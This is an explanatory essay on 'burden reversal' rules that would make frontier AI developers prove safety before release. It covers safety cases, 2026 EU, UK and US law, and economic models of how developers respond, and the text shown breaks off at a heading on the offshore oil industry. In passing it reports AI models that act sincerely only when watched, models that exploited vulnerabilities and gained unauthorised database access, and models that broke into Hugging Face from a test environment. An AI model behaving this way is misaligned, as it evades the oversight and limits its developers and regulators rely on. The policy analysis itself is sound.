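# How a duty to prove safety would change frontier AI developers' investment in safety

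## What burden reversal requires and how a developer could respond

In AI policy, burden reversal means that a developer must show its system is safe enough, instead of the government having to show that it is dangerous. The idea comes from older hazardous industries like nuclear power and aviation, where an operator has to satisfy a regulator before starting work. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed the same duty for companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Supporters expect the duty to draw money and talent into safety, while critics expect it to halt development or create a great deal of paperwork. They disagree largely about how companies behave when their revenue depends on a regulator's approval.

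### Two defaults

Burden reversal differs most clearly from ordinary regulation when there is no evidence about a model's safety. Suppose a company finishes training a model, and no one has checked whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Under ordinary rules, the company may release it, and the government or outside testers have to find any danger in time. Under burden reversal, the company can't release the model until it makes a convincing case that the model is safe in this respect.

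The default rule determines who bears the consequences when a model's safety is unknown. A company that may release an untested model has little commercial reason to test it, since testing can delay a launch but cannot bring one forward. If release depends on the test result, an untested hazard keeps the company from selling the model, so a good test becomes worth paying for. Most of the hoped-for benefits of burden reversal depend on this change in incentives.

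The strictest form of burden reversal is a default-halt rule, under which work may not start or continue unless a regulator has formally decided that the developer's case is good enough for it to go ahead. A milder law might leave a model on sale while its developer tries to justify it, and fine the developer for failing. A halt that applies only at release still lets a company train a model and use it internally. The halt could apply before training instead, but regulators would then have to judge a system that does not yet exist.

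### What goes into a safety case

These proposals centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a maximum probability of a certain kind of disaster. The arguments are the claims that together imply that the system meets those objectives, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the system and with what safeguards. The duty holder is the company legally required to make the case, and the assessor is the regulator's specialist or outside reviewer who examines it.

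Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary chatbot with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use over the internet. The developer aims to show that the chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. It makes an inability argument, which is that the model is too weak to cause such harm even if it tries. To support this, the developer consults experts on which capabilities would be dangerous, tests the model for them, and hires outsiders to attack it. Because users find better ways to prompt a model after release, the case includes a margin for improvement, and the developer has to write a new case once improvements exceed that margin. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

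The developer has to rely so heavily on argument because of the number in that objective. If a system runs for *n* years without a catastrophe, the standard 95 per cent upper bound on its yearly catastrophe rate is about 3/*n*. Getting the bound down to one in ten million would take some 30 million catastrophe-free years. No developer can wait that long, so it has to reason from things people can observe (the model failed these tests) to something they cannot (it will almost never kill a thousand people). An assessor and a developer can honestly disagree about whether that step holds, and it is also where skilful writing can best hide missing knowledge.

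In a safety case, a company has to explain why its test results make a bad outcome unlikely enough. A checklist might only require it to show that it tested its model with the best available methods. Energy, petrochemical and transport regulators moved towards safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on detailed design rules. Britain, for example, created its offshore regime in response to the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. Practitioners mostly think they do, but some engineers have long complained that they produce false assurance.

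British practice also applies a test called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires the duty holder to keep cutting risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. A company cannot refuse a safeguard merely because its price somewhat exceeds the expected benefit. A developer subject only to a fixed probability limit has no legal reason to spend more on safety once it meets the limit, whereas ALARP would require it to keep making improvements until it reaches the point of gross disproportion. But applying ALARP requires some estimate of how much risk a given measure removes, and nobody has a good one for the worst AI hazards.

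### The proposals and their claim about incentives

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of burden reversal for AI. Regulators would list the categories of risk that matter to society and set an acceptable threshold for each. Anyone developing or deploying a high-risk system would have to present evidence that their activities keep each risk below its threshold. The paper's example limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation severe enough to threaten democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock from automation. The proposal is modeled on nuclear regulation, in which American reactor designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

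Wasil and colleagues mean these limits only as examples, and their table gives no time period for them. A real regulator would have to specify one. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model, ten models a year at the limit would together carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. If the limit covered the whole industry for a year, each of the ten models would have to be ten times safer.

Developers would have an incentive to do research because they would need evidence of safety. Wasil and colleagues list three kinds of technical evidence, covering a model's behaviour, its internal workings and how the developer trained it, along with operational matters such as information security and emergency planning. One of their suggested tests concerns deception. The developer examines a batch of models that give identical answers to a chosen set of questions. Some follow instructions sincerely,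 and others do so only when they infer that someone is watching. The developer has to identify the deceptive ones from their internals alone, and has to do so repeatedly in different settings. Wasil and colleagues judged that, as of 2024, interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside these models, had produced nothing that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A company whose product depended on passing such a test would have a strong reason to fund that research.

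Buhl and colleagues ask for less than a legal halt, but their safety cases still reverse the default, because each one starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly otherwise. They recommend that developers start writing and sharing safety cases and commit to using them in release decisions. They also recommend that governments fund research and consider safety cases as a way of checking compliance with future rules. They stress that this approach is flexible. Developers may choose whatever methods suit their systems, so the regulator does not have to know in advance which safeguards are right, and the people with the most expertise do most of the work.

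*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to "incentivize compliance through an affirmative safety approach". The most hopeful prediction is that developers would compete to make better safety cases. If stronger cases were accepted sooner, a firm that is good at safety would get to market before its rivals, and they would have to catch up. This prediction depends heavily on what the assessor counts as a better case. A case can improve because the company has learned something about its model, or because it has hired people who know what assessors like to read. Competition would encourage both, and the balance between them would depend on how well the assessor can tell them apart.

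### The objection that the rule would be a ban

Sceptics objected almost immediately that nobody knows how to show that an advanced AI system is safe. Read literally, a duty to show it would therefore forbid developing such systems altogether. If officials read the duty loosely, companies might submit thousands of pages that only a firm with a large compliance department could produce, or demonstrate some narrow property, such as never using a slur, that has little to do with catastrophe. A poorly chosen test could do lasting damage, because once passing it became the accepted meaning of "safe", developers would lose their reason to look for problems the test misses.

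Much of the support for this objection comes from the proposals themselves. Buhl and colleagues write that for systems with much more dangerous capabilities "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety". Raman and colleagues warn that risk estimates for rare and novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range when a regulator wants a clear cutoff. They recommend wide safety margins and thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

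None of these authors asks for mathematical proof, which partly answers the objection. They ask for evidence that a risk is small, and for weak systems an inability argument can provide it. But this argument stops working as models improve. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A developer can hardly argue that such a model is incapable of a serious cyberattack. It has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its capabilities, and the methods for supporting either claim are much less mature. The objection is therefore stronger for today's frontier models than it was for those of 2023. Some supporters accept this consequence and would rather have development wait until the methods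 exist.

A duty to prove safety encourages investment mainly when more safety work could change the regulator's decision. If no achievable amount of work would win acceptance, a company gains little from doing somewhat more, although a real breakthrough would be enormously valuable. A company also gains little if the regulator accepts almost any document. The claim that the duty would increase safety investment is most plausible when the standard falls between these extremes. Where a real regulator would set the standard depends on politics and staffing as much as on the wording of the statute.

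### The law in December 2026

No law in force in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the American states that have legislated requires developers to have a safety case accepted before they develop a frontier model. The European Union's powers come closest. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office may now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, and adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission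 could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a remark that *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes as a new step for Brussels.

These powers are considerable, but the Commission has to decide to use them. A provider can release a model without first getting a favourable decision, and a model the Commission knows nothing about stays on the market. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. An earlier draft of the EU's code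 of practice, which Raman and colleagues quote, asked developers to state the conditions under which their own work would not proceed, which resembles a halt rule except that the developer writes the conditions.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies on disclosure. Companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, and public bodies get the means to check what companies publish. Ziosi calls the approach "trust but verify" and reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One stated aim is to generate evidence for later, perhaps stricter, laws. A company can break these laws by failing to disclose, but it does not have to persuade an official that its model is safe before releasing it.

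The American federal position is less clear. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, telling the House of Lords that the Trump administration had just issued an executive order requiring developers to submit new frontier models for review. This is a politician's one-line description in a debate. Even if it is accurate, it does not establish that developers must wait for approval before releasing a model.

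Britain uses safety cases more than most countries but has no statute on frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Two of these are that developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release and that the government has no power to restrict or halt deployment. Closing both would come close to creating a default-halt rule. The country's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, and the committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or action when the institute and a company disagree. The committee proposes, among other remedies, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

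Ministers have not committed to a duty to prove safety. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told the committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles to MPs: human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". He presented them as the start of an international conversation, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Independent experts checking how developers manage risk could form part of a burden-reversal regime, but the principles do not make a model's release depend on what the experts find.

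A legislature could also put the burden on the government, letting it block a model only if officials showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The model would go ahead if nobody produced evidence, and probably also if the evidence were mixed, since officials would have to prove that the danger was both catastrophic and imminent. The uncertainty that makes a safety case hard to write would therefore work in the developer's favour. A company could still reasonably argue that a court protects it from an official who fears blame for approving a bad model more than blame for delaying a good one.

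### Four ways to respond

Frontier developers do not yet work under a full default-halt rule, so nobody can observe how they respond to one. But we can set out the options for a company with a nearly finished model, a large computing bill and a regulator who is not yet satisfied.

A developer might respond with safety investment, meaning spending that makes the system safer or produces knowledge of how to make it safer. This includes better safeguards and research into detecting deception. Testing also counts if the developer might learn something from it and act on the result.

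A company could respond more cheaply by keeping the model as it is and making its safety case more persuasive. It could choose tests it expects to pass, put unfavorable results in an appendix and hire former regulators to anticipate objections. Some of this is legitimate, because an assessor cannot judge a muddled argument, and writing a clear one sometimes reveals a flaw in the reasoning. But outsiders may struggle to tell whether a safety-case budget pays for experiments or for writing.

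The developer might also plan its work so that the duty doesn't apply. Laws of this kind usually apply only above a threshold, such as an amount of training compute or company revenue. A developer might train a slightly smaller model, divide a project between affiliates, or keep a system for internal use if the duty begins only at release. Staying below the threshold could reduce risk if a smaller model is less dangerous, but much of the developer's ingenuity would go into getting around the law's definition of what it covers.

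Finally, a developer could relocate, moving development, testing or release to a jurisdiction where the rule does not apply. The size of the home market limits how much a developer can do this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British halt rule could therefore control what those firms sell in Britain but would do little to restrict what they train abroad, whereas an American rule would apply to several of the leading laboratories at home.

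A large company could do all of these at once, with different departments responsible for each. Raising the standard of evidence increases the reward both for solving a safety problem and for escaping the rule. Which reward grows faster depends on how expensive the problem is to solve, how good the assessor is at spotting a weak case, and how easily the company can leave.

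## What economic models predict

Economic models can show which response to burden reversal would be most profitable for an AI developer under given conditions, and what a government would have to change to make safety investment the most profitable response. Nobody can yet calculate how much a developer would spend on safety, because the costs and probabilities are unknown. Economists have long studied the general problem, in which someone who wants a particular decision has to persuade the person who makes it, usually using prosecutors, drug companies and salesmen as examples. Very little of this work concerns AI, and some of its assumptions fit AI badly.

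### A developer's choice in numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer in a country with a default-halt rule would earn 100 by releasing its new model. The developer has four options.

The developer can build a safer system at a cost of 30. The regulator accepts the resulting safety case with probability 0.8, so the expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50. The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and spend 5 on writing a more persuasive safety case. A weak assessor accepts that case with probability 0.7, for an expected payoff of 65, while a strong assessor accepts it with probability 0.3, for 25. The developer can also train a smaller model below the coverage threshold, which forgoes 40 of the value but needs no approval, so it yields 60. Relocating costs 45 and yields 55.

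With a weak assessor, drafting yields the most and safety investment the least. If the government hires better assessors, the payoff from drafting drops to 25, but the developer switches to the smaller model, which still yields 60. If lawmakers then widen the rule's coverage, so that staying below the threshold means forgoing 60 and keeping only 40, the developer relocates. Lawmakers then add a market-access condition, which requires a company that has moved abroad to satisfy the rule before selling at home. This reduces the payoff from relocating by another 40, and safety investment becomes the most profitable option.

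| Response | Weak assessor | Strong assessor | Strong assessor and wider coverage | Strong assessor, wider coverage and market-access condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a safer system | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |
| Draft persuasively | **65** | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Stay below the threshold | 60 | **60** | 40 | 40 |
| Relocate | 55 | 55 | **55** | 15 |

With these payoffs, the government needs all three measures. Without the strong assessor, drafting still pays 65 no matter how wide the coverage is, and without the wider coverage, the smaller model still pays 60. Alternatively, if public research cut the cost of building a safer system from 30 to 14, building one would pay 66, more than any other option, even with a weak assessor and none of the other reforms.

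A strong assessor must be good at telling cases apart, not just refuse more of them. If the new assessors also became harder on honest cases, and accepted the safer system with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, the payoff from safety investment would be only 30. The developer would then stay below the threshold even after all three reforms. Delay could also reduce the payoff to 30, if release were worth only 75 by the time the safety work finished. For companies racing to release similar models, delay may matter more than the direct cost of the work.

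The example assumes that the developer cares only about expected money and that customers, lawsuits and its staff's consciences give it no reason to be safe. It also makes the developer choose a single response, whereas a real company that had spent 30 on safety would spend another 5 on drafting if that raised the chance of acceptance by more than five percentage points. The payoffs are the developer's alone, so the public might rank the four responses differently.

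### Choosing the test

The acceptance probabilities above were assumed. In a model of persuasion, they follow from how the company chooses its tests and how the regulator interprets the results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both think a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. The judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but has to report its full outcome. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to a conviction 30 per cent of the time. The investigation that makes conviction most likely points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, which leads to a conviction 60 per cent of the time. The judge knows how the investigation is designed and still convicts, because after such a result guilt and innocence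 are equally likely.

Now replace the prosecutor with a developer and the judge with a regulator. Both believe, before any testing, that the system is safe with probability *p*. The regulator accepts it only if its confidence reaches *t*, which is higher than *p*. The developer picks a test that passes every safe system and passes an unsafe one with probability *x*. After a pass, the regulator's confidence is

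*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*).

The developer wants *x* to be as large as possible because a laxer test produces more passes, but a pass must leave the regulator at least *t* confident. Setting the expression equal to *t* gives *x* = *p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*). The overall chance of a pass is *p* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which simplifies to *p*/*t*.

No other test makes acceptance more likely. The regulator's confidence after testing must on average equal its confidence before testing, *p*. Otherwise the regulator could predict how the test would change its confidence on average, and would already have made that change. If it accepts with probability *A*, and only when it is at least *t* confident, then its average confidence is at least *A* × *t*, so *A* cannot exceed *p*/*t*.

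With *p* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.9, the best test wrongly passes one in nine unsafe systems, and the developer has a 0.556 probability of acceptance. Making the system safer, so that *p* is 0.7, raises that probability to 0.778. If release is worth 100, the developer will pay up to about 22 for this improvement. In the model, developers therefore have the incentive to invest in safety that supporters of burden reversal expect.

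It also implies that the systems the regulator accepts are no safer than before, with one in ten unsafe in either case. The developer exploits the regulator's greater initial trust by choosing a laxer test, which wrongly passes 26 per cent of unsafe systems instead of 11 per cent. Out of 100 models, the regulator now lets through 70 safe ones and 7.8 unsafe ones, up from 50 safe ones and about 5.6 unsafe ones. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the test itself. If the test still wrongly passed only 11 per cent of unsafe systems, the 30 unsafe models would yield 3.3 mistaken approvals. The developer's gain from the improvement would shrink from 22 extra approvals to about 18, which seems a modest loss.

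Developers would behave quite differently under the opposite default. Suppose the government may block a model only if officials are 90 per cent sure that it is dangerous. At *p* = 0.5 they are nowhere near that sure, so a developer that runs no tests and says nothing is certain to be allowed to release. Raising *p* to 0.7 doesn't change this, so the developer gains nothing from the extra safety, and a test could only hurt it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that persuasion can help only someone who has information to share that would get them a better decision than the default. In practice, the government might run its own tests, and a developer would then gain from making its model less likely to fail them. How much it gained would depend on how good those tests were.

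The model assumes that the regulator sees which test the developer chose and learns the true result. This assumption fails if developers can retest in secret. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe system with probability 1/9, five independent tries produce at least one pass with probability 1 − (8/9)^5, or about 44.5 per cent. A developer that shows the regulator only the pass will leave it 90 per cent confident that the system is safe, when the right figure is 69 per cent. A regulator that suspects retesting will refuse everyone who brings a single pass, including developers who honestly tested only once.

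This problem arises because the receiver does not know how many attempts the sender made. Concealment alone would not cause it, since Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome stays the same when the sender may withhold results, provided that the receiver knows which test the sender ran. Medicine deals with the problem through registration. Major journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, and drug companies submit trial designs to the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. Registration would be harder to police in AI, because a developer evaluates a model repeatedly during training and each saved version is in effect another try. However, five runs of the same evaluation probably share the same blind spots, so they are not independent and retrying helps the developer less than the calculation suggests.

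Two other assumptions of the original model look doubtful for AI. The first is that the developer and regulator start with the same *p*, although people in the field disagree greatly about how dangerous frontier models are. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara 2016) studies persuasion between parties who start with different beliefs. The second assumption is that tests are free. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) add a cost proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty and find that the same solution method still works. Neither extension addresses the case where the test the developer needs does not exist.

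### When a company can keep results back

A different group of models concerns a company that already knows how good its product is and decides how much to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to give the exact number.

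In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for what he calls persuasion games, and his examples include a regulated firm facing a regulator. If an assessor follows this reasoning and treats each missing test as a failed one, the developer responds by disclosing everything. The record then includes any safety improvements, and the developer gets full credit for them. In that case, burden reversal would work much as its supporters hope, and the regulator would not have to demand any particular document.

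The result requires that anyone can check claims without effort or expense, and that omissions are detectable. As Milgrom puts it, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Neither condition holds very well for a company with thousands of internal test logs. The buyer or assessor must also be suspicious enough, and participants in experiments do not always behave that way. In the experiment *Persuasion Bias in Science*, for instance, the researchers behaved as predicted but the evaluators did not.

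The most troublesome assumption for AI is that the seller knows its product's hazards. A developer that has never looked for deceptive behaviour in its model doesn't know whether there is any. If the developer reports nothing, it may have found a problem or may never have looked, and an assessor who cannot tell which has no firm basis for assuming the worst. Where not knowing about a hazard excuses a developer, it has a reason not to look. A default-halt rule removes that excuse, but only for hazards that somebody has thought to ask about.

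Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, so the buyer is not misled but doesn't learn how much worse the rest are. If a developer has run 200 evaluations and the assessor has time to study only 20, a model with 20 excellent results and 180 poor ones looks the same as one with 20 excellent results and 180 good ones, so the developer gains nothing by improving the 180. An understaffed regulator therefore reduces the developer's investment in safety. The assessor could restore much of the incentive by choosing the 20 itself after the developer has finished its work.

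Grossman shows that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when nobody can verify quality. A car buyer cannot judge how well a car is built but can see when it breaks down, and a seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals that the car is poor. Liability or compulsory insurance could work the same way for everyday AI failures. This works less well for catastrophes, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, making a promise to pay them worth little.

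### How high to set the standard

The formula *p*/*t* also shows how the incentive changes as the standard rises. The table gives the probability of acceptance before and after a developer raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.7. If *p* is at least *t*, the regulator accepts without a test.

| Required confidence *t* | Acceptance at *p* = 0.5 | Acceptance at *p* = 0.7 | Gain from the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
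| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 0.7 | 0.714 | 1 | 0.286 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.707 | 0.202 |

The developer gains nothing from safety work when it already meets the standard. The gain peaks when the standard equals the level of safety the developer could reach, then declines slowly as the standard rises. Even when the standard requires 99 per cent confidence, the safety work is worth about 20 if release is worth 100. On this evidence, a regulator could be very strict without reducing investment in safety much.

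That conclusion depends on the developer's freedom to choose any test, including a perfect one. Suppose instead that the best available test passes every safe system and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. At *p* = 0.5, a pass leaves the regulator 83 per cent confident that the system is safe. If the regulator requires 90 per cent, it refuses every time. A developer that spends money to raise *p* to 0.6 increases that confidence to 88 per cent and is still refused. At about *p* = 0.643, a pass gives the regulator 90 per cent confidence, and the probability of acceptance jumps from zero to 0.714. Developers that can reach this threshold have a very strong incentive to do so, while the rest can only stay below it, relocate or give up.

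Better tests are valuable in the same way. In this example, research that reduced wrongful passes from 20 per cent to 11 per cent would raise the probability of acceptance from zero to 0.556 without any change to the system. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to expect burden reversal to increase funding for evaluation and interpretability research. Again, the incentive works only if developers can meet the standard. Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit for the gravest risks was 1 in 100,000. If officials turned that into a demand for 99.999 per cent confidence, a developer starting from *p* = 0.5 would need a test that wrongly passed no more than about one unsafe model in 100,000. Demonstrating that error rate directly would require testing about 300,000 models known to be unsafe and catching every one. Under such a standard, the objection that the rule is really a ban would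 be correct.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models drug approval. In the model, a regulator who has to decide immediately will approve a product if the expected benefit of a good product outweighs the expected harm of a bad one. If a mistaken approval does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the regulator must be at least 90 per cent sure that the product is good. If it does 99,999 times as much harm, the regulator must be at least 99.999 per cent sure. So anyone who believes that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, and who weighs harms and benefits without any extra caution, will arrive at a standard that today's tests can't meet.

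Henry and Ottaviani mainly study tests that cost time and money. In their model, a company pays for a stream of research whose results everyone can see, and the regulator's confidence rises or falls with those results. The regulator approves the project if confidence reaches an upper threshold. The company abandons it if confidence falls to a lower threshold, where the chance of success no longer justifies the expense. They prove that raising the upper threshold also raises the lower one, so a tougher standard makes companies give up sooner.

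A simplified example shows how a stricter standard of proof can reduce safety testing. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 to a developer, and that tests good enough for 90 per cent confidence cost 40, while tests good enough for 99 per cent cost 55. If the developer thinks its model is 50 per cent likely to be safe, it expects to win acceptance with probability 0.556 under the lower standard. The expected gain of 55.6 exceeds the cost of the tests, so it runs them. Under the higher standard, the probability falls to 0.505, and the expected gain of 50.5 is less than the cost of the tests. The developer drops the model without running them, so nobody learns whether it was safe.

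The regulator in this model does not pay for the research, so it tends to ask for too much. If it can keep demanding more evidence, companies anticipate this and quit early. Henry and Ottaviani find that both the regulator and the company do better if the regulator commits in advance to a standard somewhat more lenient than the one it would later want to apply. Henry and Ottaviani see rough versions of both regimes in American drug law. After 1938 the FDA gradually gained the power to demand more data from a company, and amendments passed in 1962 moved it towards setting standards before research began. For AI, their finding favours a published standard over open-ended negotiation, although a regulator will struggle to commit to one while the science of testing changes every few months.

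They also show that, when research is costly enough, society does better still if the company may make a single take-it-or-leave-it request and the regulator cannot ask for more. The cost at which this holds depends on the stakes. Officials can use past approvals to help estimate the harm from a bad drug, but they have little such evidence for frontier AI, and I would not want a developer's own estimate to decide the matter.

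The largest mismatch with AI is that the product in this model never changes. A drug molecule is either good or bad, so a company that gets poor results can only test further or walk away. An AI developer can retrain its system. Poor results might lead it to fix the problem, as the policy intends, or to adjust the system until it passes the test. Henry and Ottaviani's results therefore apply to spending on evidence but not to spending on the system itself. They also note that the outcome would be the same if the company saw its results privately, as long as it could verifiably disclose them and the regulator observed how long the research lasted. A developer that retests in secret violates the second condition.

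### Effort goes where the measurement is

A safety case covers some things that assessors can measure and others that they can barely observe, whereas the models so far have treated safety as a single quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that rewarding only the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. In their example, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may work harder, but they may also stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills that the tests cover.

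The effect depends on how the two kinds of work interact. Let *B*₁ be the value of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. Let *C*₂₂ be the rate at which unmeasured work gets harder as the agent does more of it, and *C*₁₂ the amount by which doing one kind makes the other harder. If the measurement is free of error, the best reward for measured work is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

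When *B*₁ = *B*₂ = 10 and *C*₂₂ = 2, the best reward is 10, the full value of the work, if the two kinds of work don't affect each other (*C*₁₂ = 0). If they compete for the same people, the best reward falls to 5 when *C*₁₂ = 1 and to zero when *C*₁₂ = 2. If they help each other, with *C*₁₂ = −1, it rises to 15. Measurement error reduces the best reward further, because a cautious agent needs compensation for the risk of an unfair result.

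A default-halt rule makes the whole value of release depend on the assessor's verdict, which gives developers a strong incentive to satisfy the assessor. An assessor can count how often a model refuses to help with a dangerous chemistry question more easily than it can establish whether the model would behave the same way if it inferred that nobody was watching. If both problems need the same scarce researchers, the rule will tend to move them from studying unobserved behavior to improving refusals. Work on the most worrying hazard could therefore fall even if total spending on safety rose.

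Some safety work may escape this problem. A tool for reading an AI model's internal workings might help a developer pass today's tests and also detect deception that those tests miss. Strongly rewarding the measured work would then benefit the unmeasured work too. Which case is more common is an empirical question that can't be settled with the economic model. The economic model also assumes that the developer's attention is limited. A rich developer can hire more people, but only as fast as the field trains them.

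Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is often to weaken the incentive. They show that when the unmeasured part of a job is essential, the employer should pay a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk. In their model, the worker will put in some effort without a bonus, and a fixed wage leaves the employer free to direct that effort. A halt rule leaves little room to weaken the incentive, but staged permissions would soften the rule by requiring less evidence for a limited release than for a general one.

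They also find that an employer who can divide tasks between two people should give the easily measured ones to one person and the rest to the other. Applied to AI, that would mean holding developers to standards that assessors can check, and paying someone else, such as a public laboratory, to work on problems that have no good test. Developers would still have to let those researchers study their models.

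### Research that rivals can copy

A safety case needs both general methods, such as one for detecting deception, and evidence about the specific model. Developers have different incentives to produce each. Evidence about one company's model is of little use to anyone else, whereas a general method would help every developer, and rivals can use it without paying once it is public.

In a simple example, four developers could all use an alignment method that costs 60 to develop. Without burden reversal, the method is worth 5 to each of them, or 20 in total, so developing it makes no commercial sense. Under burden reversal, it is worth 25 to each, or 100 in total, because it helps them win acceptance. The research is now worth doing for the industry as a whole, but a developer that pays for it alone spends 60 to gain 25. Each developer therefore waits for another to pay, and the research goes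 unfunded even though its value has risen fivefold.

A developer could keep the method secret. If that made it the only company able to sell a frontier model for a year, the research might easily repay its cost. But its rivals would build their models without the method, and might each spend another 60 rediscovering it. If the regulator published accepted safety cases, it would spread good methods but reduce the reward for inventing them.

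*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem, in which a single provider rents its language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The firms bear the cost of such accidents. The provider can make the model safer for all of them through extra training, and each firm can add training for its own use. The provider recovers only part of the benefit of its training through the access fees it negotiates, so it may invest less than would maximise the industry's profit. The firms generally invest more than that level because they compete with each other.

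In this model, a legal minimum level of safety makes both the provider and the firms invest more in safety. A strict minimum also cuts their profits, which may slow adoption or make the provider leave the market. The firms pay the provider something for its safety work, but rival laboratories pay nothing to copy a published method, so the shortfall in shared alignment research would probably be larger.

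Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as developers add safety training data, following the same kind of curve that describes other improvements in machine learning. This assumption is reasonable for problems like rude or ill-informed answers from chatbots, but nobody has found such a curve for deception, where any progress may require a new idea. The regulator in the model also sets a minimum level of safety directly, whereas an assessor reading a safety case has to infer the level from the developer's evidence.

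Even the finding that minimum standards help depends on the model's assumptions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer followed by specialists who adapt its technology, with a legal minimum on each party's safety investment. If either party abstains, both earn nothing. According to Tsoy, weak regulation can backfire in that model, but the effect disappears in Tsoy's version, which has a different cost curve and includes competition and bargaining over fees. A government that wanted to start with a mild rule and tighten it later should probably not assume that the mild rule would do no harm.

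A levy would address the underfunding of shared research more directly than a higher standard of proof would. In the example with four developers, charging each one 15 would pay for the method. Each would gain 25 from it, and none could save money by waiting for the others to pay.

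## Evidence from the UK offshore industry

Britain's offshore oil and gas industry has worked under a default-halt rule since the 1990s, and the regulator has published figures on what companies spent in response. Conditions there favoured investment in safety more than they would in AI, because engineers already knew how to make a platform safer, with better valves, fire protection and shelters, and an oil company cannot move a North Sea field to another country. If the duty to prove safety had produced only paperwork offshore, there would be little reason to expect more from it in AI.

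### Piper Alpha and the 1992 regulations

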